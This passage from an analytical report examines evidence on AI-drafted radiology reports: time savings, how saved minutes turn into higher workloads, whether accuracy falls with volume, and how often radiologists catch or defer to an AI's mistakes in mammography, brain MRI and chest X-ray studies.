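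The university's publicity made stronger claims than the paper. Northwestern Engineering's *New AI Transforms Radiology with Speed, Accuracy Never Seen Before* leads with a productivity boost of "up to 40 percent", which was the best result any individual radiologist achieved. In the article, one of the researchers says the tool "doubled our efficiency". On the study's measure, that would mean 50% less time per case, which no radiologist in the study reached. The article also describes the drafts as 95% complete, but the paper reports that edits to a typical draft amounted to 31% of its words for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays. Most of the researchers had applied for patents, and the university is starting to commercialise the tool.

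### Other studies of draft reports

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test in three Chinese hospitals. Twenty trainee radiologists were randomly assigned to work with or without draft reports from a small model called Janus-Pro-CXR. Both groups reported on the same 296 patients, with one trainee from each group assigned to each patient. The drafts cut the average time per report by 18.3%, from 147.6 to 120.6 seconds, which means 22% more X-rays an hour. Expert reviewers rated the quality of the reports written with AI at 4.36 out of 5, compared with 4.12 for the others.

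The trial shows that AI can help trainees write reports faster, but the researchers did not time the next step, in which a senior radiologist reviewed, revised and signed each report. They suggest that better drafts would speed up this step. It might instead slow down if the senior radiologist had to look harder for mistakes that both the AI and the trainee had made.

The trainees with AI also diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, compared with 36.1% for those without. Both groups assessed the same patients, so the trainees with AI made about 48 more diagnoses. Bai and colleagues think the AI gave trainees the confidence to turn a "possible" finding into a definite one. Whether this is good depends on how many of those 48 patients had pneumonia, which the higher quality scores do not show.

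The largest saving comes from a study in Singapore. Sridharan and colleagues had eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays without AI, then read them again four weeks later with software that sorted the queue and drafted reports from its findings for the radiologists to accept or change. The median time from opening an X-ray to finishing the report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. For normal X-rays, it fell to 12 seconds.

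Several features of the study exaggerate the gain. The radiologists had seen every image before, the AI session always came second, and each session was timed by a different system. The reported fall in mean turnaround, from 876 minutes to 82, is even harder to interpret. The clock started when a radiologist began a reporting session, so the figures exclude any earlier wait. Each radiologist had about 132 X-rays. Even at four minutes each, reading them all would take under nine hours, yet mean turnaround without AI was more than 14 hours. Something other than reading must have filled most of that time.

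The 12 seconds matter most for sign-off. Accepting a ready-made normal report saves dictation, but the radiologists may also have searched these images less, as critics of mandatory sign-off predict. The study's data can't separate these two explanations. Sridharan and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but they are reassured that radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings from 47% of the X-rays and added a finding to 3%. The removals show that radiologists checked the marks, but not how carefully they searched elsewhere.

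Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies of AI-written reports published up to May 2026. None had a low risk of bias, and only five were prospective or took place in real workflows. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence on time and editing as very low. In one study, AI cut the reading time for a brain MRI from 61 to 53 seconds. In another, radiologists took 18.3 seconds to edit an AI-written impression (the short conclusion at the end of a report), compared with 12.2 seconds for the baseline. Radiologists had apparently written the baseline impressions, so the result shows that the AI's text needed more editing than theirs, not that editing it took longer than dictating from scratch.

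### What the companies claim

Rad AI sells software that writes the impression from a radiologist's dictated findings. The company says the software saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift, according to Imaging Technology News. That saving, about 11% of the shift, is believable because it is within the range of the published studies, but the company is the article's only source for it.

Harrison.ai, which makes software that drafts whole reports, claims much more. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company cites a pilot study in which drafts cut reporting time by 49%. It also says that, on average, the drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist reading unaided had missed. The announcement doesn't give the rate at which radiologists caught errors in the drafts, which is also needed to assess sign-off.

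| Source | Cut in time | Extra cases per hour | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad AI, in Imaging Technology News | 11% | 13% | A whole shift, by the company's account |
| Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues | 15.5% | 18% | X-rays in everyday practice, before and after |
| Bai and colleagues | 18.3% | 22% | Trainees' chest X-ray reports, before senior review |
| *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* | 49% | 96% | The company's pilot study |
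| Sridharan and colleagues | 77% | 337% | A second reading of the same X-rays, with AI |

The third column assumes that radiologists fill all the saved time with more cases of the same kind. The two more realistic studies of drafts found similar time savings, of 15% to 20%. The bigger figures come from a company's pilot and from radiologists rereading images they had already seen. Newer models may well do better than those Northwestern tested in 2023 and 2024, but a hospital should ask for evidence from radiologists doing their normal work.

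Harrison.ai announced a Breakthrough designation, which the FDA granted in November 2026. Aidoc had received one in June for First Read, which would draft chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). The FDA grants the designation, on preliminary evidence, to devices that might improve the diagnosis or treatment of serious conditions. The designation gives a company more contact with the FDA during development and priority when it applies to sell the device. It does not permit sales or confirm that the device is safe or saves time. Harrison.ai states that its drafting software is for investigational use only, and that 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. Some of the others are too recent to have finished the process.

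Both companies cite turnaround times to support their case. Harrison.ai points out that turnaround for Medicare outpatient imaging roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024, while Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) cites a similar rise between 2014 and 2023. Faster reporting could shorten those waits, but only if departments leave some of the saved time unused.

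### Where the saved minutes go

Suppose X-rays arrive at random and one radiologist reads them. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait before she opens an X-ray is

W = s·u/(1 − u)

where s is the average time per reading and u is the share of her time that she is busy. If she is busy 95% of the time and takes 189 seconds per X-ray, as at Northwestern without drafts, the average wait is 60 minutes. With drafts she takes 160 seconds. If the number of X-rays stays the same, she is busy only 80% of the time and the wait drops to 11 minutes. If the department sends her more X-rays until she is 95% busy again, the wait climbs back to 51 minutes.

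Real departments have several radiologists and uneven workloads, but the trade-off is much the same. Saving 15% of the time per reading can shorten the queue a lot or raise output by 18%. A department that uses all the saved time for more readings shortens its queue only a little.

Researchers rarely track what happens to the time AI saves. Only three of the 48 studies that Wenderott and colleagues reviewed calculated how much work the AI had saved, and none measured the mental effort of the work that remained. The Northwestern researchers express their saving as staffing, with 67 radiologist shifts doing the work of 79. Bai and colleagues estimate that a radiologist who reads 200 chest X-rays a day would save 90 minutes, which she could spend on complex cases or on resting her eyes. She could also use the time to read another 45 X-rays. Payment per exam encourages this in the US, and the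 shortage of radiologists encourages it almost everywhere.

AI may also unintentionally make a radiologist's work harder. In Singapore, 39% of the X-rays were normal, and by a rough calculation from the median times, they accounted for 39% of the reading time without AI and 13% with it. A radiologist who worked that way all day would read far more abnormal images per hour, with less time on easy ones in between.

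UK consultants spend about 48% of their time on reporting, so cutting reporting time by 15.5% would free only about 7% of their week, or 45 minutes in a ten-hour day. Rising demand could use up that time within a few years. Complex imaging is growing faster than the UK consultant workforce. If AI drafts also raised reporting output by 18% for CT and MRI, which Northwestern did not test, the extra output would cover the difference for about nine years at recent average growth rates, or less than four at last year's. By then, each radiologist would be signing 18% more reports in the same hours.

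## Whether accuracy falls as each radiologist reads more

Hospitals were asking radiologists to read more long before software could draft a report, and researchers have tried to measure how the added reading affects accuracy. Their results provide a baseline for judging what might happen if AI drafts lead each radiologist to sign 18% more reports, but they are less consistent than the usual warnings about overwork imply.

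### Reading at double speed

A 2015 experiment used 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis from a teaching hospital. Researchers timed five radiologists to find each one's normal pace, then had each report 12 scans at that pace and another 12, of similar difficulty, twice as fast. The radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed, and four of the five did worse when rushed. The difference is probably not due to chance, but with so few scans, the true increase could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 misses per 100 scans.

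A radiologist who has to finish a CT in half the time almost certainly spends less time searching the images. AI drafts shorten reading by less than that. In the more realistic studies, they saved 15% to 20% of the time per X-ray, and some of that was presumably time spent on dictation, not searching.

The type of scan probably matters too. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of CT scans of the bowel, cites evidence that radiologists may be able to read plain X-rays quickly with little loss of accuracy, but that reading quickly commonly reduces accuracy on CT scans, which contain many images. A hospital that expects drafts to save as much time on CT as on X-rays would therefore be taking a bigger risk.

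Experiments of this kind are small. In an article covered by Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Muroff and Berlin object that many papers on reading speed generalise from a few radiologists reading a few scans.

### Busy shifts

Larger studies compare busy shifts with quiet ones, and they are easy to misread. *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* (Hanna et al., 2018) analysed 2.9 million exams from a practice whose radiologists read remotely. Reviewers had found major errors in 4,294 of them (0.15%). Shifts with a major error averaged 119 exams, compared with 68 for all shifts.

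That gap looks damning, but a busy shift offers more chances for an error. Suppose half of all shifts have 20 exams and half have 100, and radiologists are equally accurate in both. The busy shifts produce five times as many errors, so the average shift with an error has about 87 exams, while the average shift has 60. If errors are rare and accuracy is constant, the average volume of shifts with an error is

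m + s²/m

where m is the average volume of all shifts and s is the standard deviation. On the figures from Hanna and colleagues (68 and 60), that gives about 121. The gap they found is therefore roughly what one would expect if volume had no effect on accuracy.

In *Work overload and diagnostic errors in radiology*, Kasalak and colleagues (2023) took 49 CT scans on which a Dutch radiologist had overlooked something important, and compared the radiologist's workload that day with their own daily average. Allegretto reports in *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* that workload was 21% above average on the days with errors. The same problem arises here, because a radiologist who reads more scans in a day will tend to make more errors even at constant accuracy. If a radiologist's daily output had a standard deviation of 46% of their average, this effect alone would make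 their error days 21% busier. That is a lot of variation, but it is possible in a university hospital where radiologists spend some days largely on other duties. With a standard deviation of 25%, the effect would explain only 6 of the 21 percentage points.

Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, avoided the problem by calculating errors per exam. They found 643 errors in more than 250,000 CT and MRI exams that brain and spine specialists had read at one US academic hospital.

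| Exams read in the shift | Known errors per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|
| 19 or fewer | 1.34 |
| 20 to 28 | 1.88 |
| 29 or more | 2.60 |

When the researchers split the shifts differently, the rate was 2.44 for shifts of 25 to 66 exams and 3.03 for shifts of 67 to 90. The researchers call the highest rate 226% higher than the lowest, but it is 2.26 times as high, or 126% higher.

This is the best evidence here that accuracy falls with volume, but it has weaknesses. The researchers picked the cut-offs that separated the groups most clearly, which tends to exaggerate differences. They did not adjust for shift length or exam difficulty. Their earlier analysis covered 564 patients, according to AuntMinnie's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*. Patient Safety Solutions notes that this analysis also linked errors to *longer* reading times. Difficult scans probably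 take longer and produce more errors, so it is hard to tell from everyday records how hurrying affects accuracy.

If volume is the cause, the effect of a moderate increase looks small. Shifts of 67 to 90 exams had about 73% more volume than shifts of 25 to 66 (taking the middle of each range) and a 24% higher error rate. On that slope, reading 18% more exams would mean about 7% more errors per exam, or one extra known error in roughly 6,000 exams. The true number of extra errors would be higher, because the hospital's checks found only a fraction of all errors.

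Ivanovic and colleagues recommend a limit of 19 to 26 exams per shift. They also cite a 2012 guideline from the Royal College of Radiologists that allows up to six CT or MRI exams an hour, or 54 in a nine-hour shift. A department whose radiologists read 52 exams a shift would need twice as many shifts to get down to 26, and most departments don't have enough radiologists to cover them.

### Long shifts and nights

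Some studies link errors more to fatigue than to volume. Hanna and colleagues found that errors occurred nine hours into the shift on average and peaked between hours 10 and 12. If errors were spread evenly over a 12-hour shift, they would average six hours in, so this timing is better evidence than their volume figures, unless the busiest hours also came late. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study of ten trainees in which major discrepancies rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours of long shifts. However, Kasalak and colleagues found no significant rise towards the end of an ordinary working day.

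Night work has a smaller effect than one might expect. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites major discrepancy rates of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and CT. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rates were 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior staff corrected slightly fewer emergency reports from the night shift than from the day shift, though the difference could be due to chance. Night staff had 20 reports an hour to write and day staff had 26, so the lighter load may have offset the effect of working at night.

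AI drafts would raise the number of reports per hour without lengthening the shift, so studies of pace are more relevant than studies of tiredness. Trainees may be especially sensitive to pace. Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues found that their hospital's trainees had nearly three times the odds of a miss on higher-volume shifts, according to Radiology Business.

### A million mammograms

The strongest evidence against a decline comes from breast screening. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports CO-OPS, a trial in 46 English screening centres with 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. About half the readers were radiologists, and most of the others were specially trained radiographers.

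The two readers normally work through a batch of mammograms in the same order. If attention fades during a batch, both will be least attentive when reading the same women's mammograms. The trial reversed the order for one reader in a randomly chosen half of the batches. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. They also disagreed about equally often. But the median batch had only 35 women, which takes less than half an hour to read, so attention may not have had time to fade.

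Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, reanalysed the data and followed readers through up to 200 mammograms without a 20-minute break. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. Readers recalled 4.7% of women at the start and 3.2% at the end. Differences between patients can't explain the drop, because it occurred for both readers when two of them read the same batch in opposite orders. The share of cancers detected did not change significantly.

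A small loss in detection is still possible. The researchers estimate that every five further mammograms multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998 (margin of error 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 mammograms, that compounds to a fall of about 4%, with a range from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. This is close to the result of a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, in which detections fell by 5% over the first 100 mammograms, although the researchers contrast the two. In both countries, radiologists also raised about ten fewer false alarms per 1,000 women by the hundredth mammogram, so some programmes might welcome the trade-off between fewer false alarms and slightly fewer detections.

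These readers chose their own pace and could stop when they felt their attention slipping. A radiologist with a long queue and a productivity target has less freedom to do so. CO-OPS shows that speeding up during a session doesn't necessarily do much harm, but it didn't test what happens when a manager adds 50 mammograms to a radiologist's day.

### Rare targets

People tend to miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain it with a model in which the searcher decides whether a suspicious spot is the target and when to stop looking. When targets are rare, the searcher demands stronger evidence before saying yes and stops looking sooner, but her underlying ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue stays the same.

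Suppose a radiologist's suspicion of cancer follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for healthy women and 2.5 for women with cancer, and she recalls anyone who scores above 1.75. She recalls 4.0% of the healthy women and 77% of those with cancer. If a long run of normal mammograms raises her threshold to 1.85, those rates fall to 3.2% and 74%. False alarms therefore fall by a fifth and detections by 4%, close to the changes seen over the course of 100 mammograms in England and Norway.

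These studies show that after many mostly normal images, readers change in the way the model predicts for rare targets. The match is suggestive, but the studies don't test the low-prevalence effect itself, because cancer did not become rarer as the readers worked through a batch.

AI could weaken or strengthen the effect. Autonomous reporting would weaken it, because cancers would make up a larger share of the images left for radiologists. If radiologists still read everything and the AI marks most of the cancers, the rare target is an unmarked cancer, which appeared in only one of 833 readings in the earlier screening example. The model predicts that radiologists will search unmarked images less thoroughly, even without time pressure.

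### A ten-second countdown

A doctor in a hurry may also rely more on the AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this in pathology, where doctors examine tissue samples. Twenty-eight pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

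Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. They recorded automation bias when someone's first estimate, made alone, was correct but their second was wrong after the AI gave wrong advice. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates (7%), split equally between images with and without the countdown. In another 29 cases, the AI's advice led someone to correct a mistake.

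The countdown increased people's average reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure. When the AI misled people, their estimates were off by 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but each group had only 19 cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), the first report of this experiment, cites one earlier study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which time pressure reduced it.

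The 7% is hard to interpret. It is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the AI misled people in more than 7% of the cases where it was wrong. But some people would have crossed the 25% line on a second estimate even without AI, and nobody estimated twice without it to show how many.

On average, the AI made people more accurate. The countdown raised the typical error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without AI and from 11.7 to 12.2 with it, so people hurrying with AI were still more accurate than people without AI who had no time limit. But the people with AI were adjusting a number it had given them. A radiologist also has to search for things the AI has not marked, and this experiment could not show whether hurrying makes that search less accurate.

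### Lung clots at eight sites

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 CT scans for suspected lung clots, signed by 389 radiologists in everyday practice at one academic health system between 2012 and 2024. The health system's eight sites introduced an AI tool at different times between August 2019 and July 2022. When the tool detected a possible clot, it moved the scan up the queue and showed the radiologist an orange alert with a heat map.

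| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| These scans per radiologist per month | 5.3 | 10.4 |
| Hours from order to diagnosis | 3.57 | 3.72 |
| Scans with a clot diagnosed | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| Patients who died within 30 days | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| Patients who died within a year | 11.7% | 11.8% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' figures support a much weaker claim than their conclusion that radiologists handled twice the volume at the same speed with no change in mortality.

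A radiologist who reads 10.4 of these scans a month reads about one every two working days, while the neuroradiologists in the shift study often read dozens of exams in a day. The number of lung-clot scans she reads could double without making her noticeably busier. The paper doesn't report the radiologists' total workloads. After the AI was introduced, 187 radiologists signed these scans, compared with 309 over the longer period before, so part of the rise may be due to a smaller group doing more of this work.

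The time from order to diagnosis, which the paper sometimes calls "reading time", includes the waits for the scanner and in the queue. If radiologists had cut each reading from ten minutes to five, the average time from order to diagnosis would have fallen by 0.08 hours, close to the standard error of the comparison (0.07).

One-year mortality was unchanged, but 30-day mortality rose by 0.79 percentage points, more than five times the standard error. The rise may be unrelated to the AI, since the later period includes the pandemic and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%.

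Mortality is also an insensitive measure of reading errors. About one scan in ten shows a clot, and treatment cuts the death rate from over 30% to under 10%. If radiologists missed an extra 5% of clots, deaths among all scanned patients would rise by roughly 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.1 percentage points. The study would not have detected that rise, because the standard error for 30-day deaths was 0.15 percentage points.

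Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's flags for clots in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them so carefully. Fear of a lawsuit would also make them reject fewer flags. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing which flagged patients really had clots.

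When the AI found no clot, radiologists agreed 97% of the time, but this is weak evidence of how carefully they looked. The clots that only the radiologist reported are more informative. They appeared on 1.6% of all scans, while clots that both reported appeared on 8.9%, so the AI had not flagged about 15% of the scans on which radiologists diagnosed a clot. Radiologists kept making such diagnoses at a similar rate for five years, so they were evidently still searching the scans the AI had not flagged.

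Some of the extra diagnoses may have been wrong. In 54% of the few patients who had another scan within 30 days, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot on the later scan, though treatment could have dissolved some clots by then. The radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert appeared, so they may often have formed an opinion first, an advantage that other designs may not offer.

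The study includes one rough test of whether radiologists who read more scans defer more to the AI. The quarter of radiologists who read the most of these scans accepted 83.7% of the AI's flags, and the quarter who read the fewest accepted 84.1%. Night staff rejected slightly fewer flags than day staff, but that could be chance. Neither comparison shows whether a radiologist defers more on busier days.

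### From volume to missed findings

Researchers have measured a higher error rate on busier shifts, more misses when radiologists read CT scans twice as fast, and a modest increase in pathologists' reliance on AI when they work against a countdown. The most important claim for sign-off, that radiologists catch fewer of the AI's misses when they have more cases, remains an inference because none of these studies measured the share they catch at two different workloads.

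A trial could measure this, but it would have to be large because the AI rarely misses a cancer. To have a good chance of telling a catch rate of 70% from one of 35%, the trial would need about 30 cancers that the AI had missed in each group. At one such cancer in 833 readings, that means about 25,000 readings per group. Telling 70% from 60% would take about 350 missed cancers and nearly 300,000 readings per group. CO-OPS had twice that number of women in each group.

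## Whether radiologists catch the AI's mistakes

A trial in ordinary practice would have to be very large, so experimenters instead choose images that the AI got wrong, or invent wrong advice and present it as the AI's. The radiologists in these experiments have no queue of patients waiting, so the results measure how well they check the AI under fairly easy conditions.

### Invented advice on mammograms

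Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, ran the best-known of these experiments. Twenty-seven radiologists gave each of 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, which helps decide what happens to the patient next. An AI system appeared to suggest a category each time, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. The suggestions for ten training mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the share of mammograms that each group categorised correctly:

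| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most (over 15 years on average) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who copied the supposed AI every time would have got 70% of the 40 mammograms right. On these figures, the most experienced radiologists got about 71% right and the least experienced about 62%, so the least experienced would have done better by always copying it.

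The table compares two sets of mammograms, and if the 12 with wrong suggestions were also harder to read, the suggestions explain only part of the drop. But a drop of 60 percentage points is too large for harder cases alone to explain. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

### Cancers that the AI missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a University of Nottingham study, bears more directly on sign-off because it used a commercial tool's real errors and compared the same readers with and without the tool. It tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 mammograms without AI, then judged them again six weeks later with a tool from Lunit, which marked any region that it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers deliberately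 chose many cases that the tool had got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on the mammograms of 14 of the 20 healthy women.

For the 14 cancers the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI (ten cancers) and 39% with the AI's output on the screen (five or six).

The false marks did no such harm. Among the 14 healthy women who had them, specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. These breasts looked suspicious to people too, and a typical reader working without AI wanted to recall 11 of the 14 women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one example where the tool scored its three marks at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. A low score may have reassured them about a spot that would otherwise have worried them.

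The missing marks may not explain all of the fall in sensitivity. Everyone read first without AI and then with it, and in the second round they recalled fewer women in both groups of 14. Perhaps they had become more reluctant to recall anyone. In the bell-curve model of rare targets described earlier, a reluctance large enough to explain the drop in false alarms would by itself lower sensitivity from 71% to about 51%. By this rough calculation, the missing marks would account for about 12 of the 32 percentage points.

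Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" led readers to overlook the tumours. The eye-tracking data modestly support this. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers' eyes settled on a point 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it, a difference of 6%. That difference seems too small to explain why detection nearly halved. Readers probably looked at some of these tumours and decided against a recall because the AI hadn't marked them.

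### What the two catch rates do to signed reports

The table applies the formula for the sensitivity of signed reports to the Nottingham figures, again assuming that the radiologist accepts 95% of the AI's correct marks.

| AI sensitivity | Signed reports, catch rate 71% | Signed reports, catch rate 39% | Gain needed on marked cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 1.7 points |
| 80% | 90.2% | 83.8% | 8 points |
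| 65% | 86.6% | 75.4% | 17 points |

Even at 39%, the radiologist's check improves on an AI with a sensitivity of 80%. The last column concerns a different comparison, between the radiologist with the AI and the same radiologist without it. If u is the share of the AI-marked cancers that she would find unaided, she finds

s·u + (1 − s)·0.71

of all cancers without the AI, and

s·a + (1 − s)·0.39

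with it. The AI therefore helps her only if

a − u > 0.32(1 − s)/s.

If using an AI makes a radiologist overlook more of the cancers it fails to mark, it has to improve her detection of the ones it does mark to make up for the loss. An AI with a sensitivity of 80% has to raise that detection rate by eight percentage points, for example from 87% to 95%. An AI with a sensitivity of 95% has to raise it by less than two points. So a good AI can improve a radiologist's overall results even while making her much worse at catching its mistakes.

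Studies that count all cancers together tend to favour AI for this reason. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and told the two groups apart better when they used AI. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* reports that the 12 radiologists spent more time on regions that contained tumours. Their average sensitivity and specificity did not change measurably.

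In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the Milan breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane contrasts the Nottingham result with a study published in the same journal a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to breast specialists in the share of women in whom they detected cancer. He thinks the results differ because of who was reading with the AI. A simpler explanation is that the Nottingham figure covers only cancers the AI had missed, while the other study's figure covers all cancers.

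A French study comes closest to measuring every quantity in the formula. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers for 220 women. The second readers could accept, dismiss or add to the boxes that a first reader had drawn. The first reader was an AI in about half the cases and a radiologist in the others.

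Together, AI and human first readers marked the cancer in 316 of 368 readings (86%). The second readers accepted 303 of those 316 marks (a = 0.96) and found the cancer in 20 of the 52 readings where the first readers had missed it (c = 0.38). This was above the break-even catch rate of 0.25, so the check raised sensitivity, but only to 88%. It changed false alarms much more, cutting them by about a third, from 394 to 256. Second readers dismissed 193 of the original false alarms and added 55 of their own.

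The radiologists were also more sceptical of the AI than of colleagues. The odds that they would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI, mostly because they dismissed more of its false alarms. Telling them whether the first reader was AI or human raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. Some of the researchers worked for Hera-MI, which makes the AI. The set also had far more cancers than a set from a screening programme would have.

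### False marks on brain scans

Less experienced radiologists may find false marks harder to dismiss. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, gave nine radiologists 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries to check for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst and bleed. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half the scans had at least one false AI mark, and the others had only correct ones. The researchers first showed the radiologists five examples in which the AI was right, and told them to look at its marks before the scan itself.

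The table shows how often radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm at the places the AI had falsely marked.

| Radiologists | Without AI | With the false mark |
|---|---|---|
| In training, under a year in neuroradiology | 63% | 23% |
| Certified radiologists | 60% | 47% |
| Certified neuroradiologists | 63% | 63% |

The trainees recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of nine when they saw the false marks. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it, which fits the mock jurors' verdicts.

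AI also raised overall sensitivity from 88% to 97%, left specificity at 79% and cut average reading time by 24%. The radiologists may have saved time by searching the unmarked arteries less, but the AI had not missed any of the aneurysms in the set, so the experiment could not show whether searching less would make them overlook aneurysms the AI missed. Many of the radiologists assumed that the developers had tuned the software to miss very little and weren't much concerned about its misses. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) covers a study of everyday practice in which an AI tool helped radiologists find more brain aneurysms.

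### Wrong advice with a heatmap

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes an experiment, also led by Pesapane, on whether an explanation helps radiologists spot wrong advice. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: alone, with AI, and with AI plus a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which areas most influenced the AI. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible.

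| | AI's advice shown first | AI's advice shown after the radiologist's own reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 36.1% misled | 33.9% misled |
| AI with heatmap | 17.8% misled | 17.2% misled |

Each percentage is a share of 180 judgements on the altered cases. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's advice made almost no difference here and prevented only four errors in the 180 judgements. When the advice came first, without a heatmap, it misled the least experienced radiologists in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%.

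The heatmap seems to have halved the problem, but it always came in the third round, after the radiologists had seen every mammogram twice. They may have remembered some cases or learned to doubt the AI. The benefit was also smaller in the adjusted analysis, where the odds of being misled by advice shown first were 44% lower with the heatmap. The raw counts in the table imply they were 62% lower.

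The AI's advice did not cause all of the 36% either. Without the AI, the radiologists misjudged about 14% of the mammograms for which the researchers had left its advice unaltered. If the cases with altered advice were about as difficult, some of the apparent bias was ordinary error that happened to match the AI's.

### Radiologists who trust the AI too little

The largest of these experiments suggests the opposite. For the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 Stanford patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's history and whether they saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each abnormality. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and decided whether the patient needed follow-up. The researchers compared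 these answers with the pooled judgement of five experienced chest specialists. They did not plant any errors in the AI's estimates.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's by 18% of the average gap, but their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took 4% longer. The patient's history did make them slightly more accurate, which supports the argument that radiologists contribute something by considering context.

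The averages hide gains and losses. AI helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when its estimate was somewhere in the middle. To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

L = b·A + d·H

L is the radiologist's final log-odds of disease. It combines H, the log-odds from her own reading, with A, the log of the factor by which the AI's output should change those odds. The weight she gives A is b, and the weight she gives H is d. Both weights would be 1 if she used the two sources perfectly. The researchers define automation bias as b greater than d, and automation neglect as b less than d. They estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.87, which is strong neglect.

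Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives an output that is six times as common in patients who have the abnormality as in those who don't. If this were fresh evidence, her odds should rise to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. With the estimated weights, her probability rises only to about 32%.

But the AI analyses the same X-ray she does. If its output reflects a shadow she has already taken into account, it might justify raising the odds by a factor of only 1.2, to a probability of 23%. According to the model that fitted best, radiologists ignore this overlap, so she would again go up to 32%, which is now too far. Ignoring the overlap makes her underuse the AI when its output adds new information and overreact when it repeats what she already knew. When the AI gave a probability of 20% to 60%, radiologists on average raised their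 own estimates, though they should usually have lowered them.

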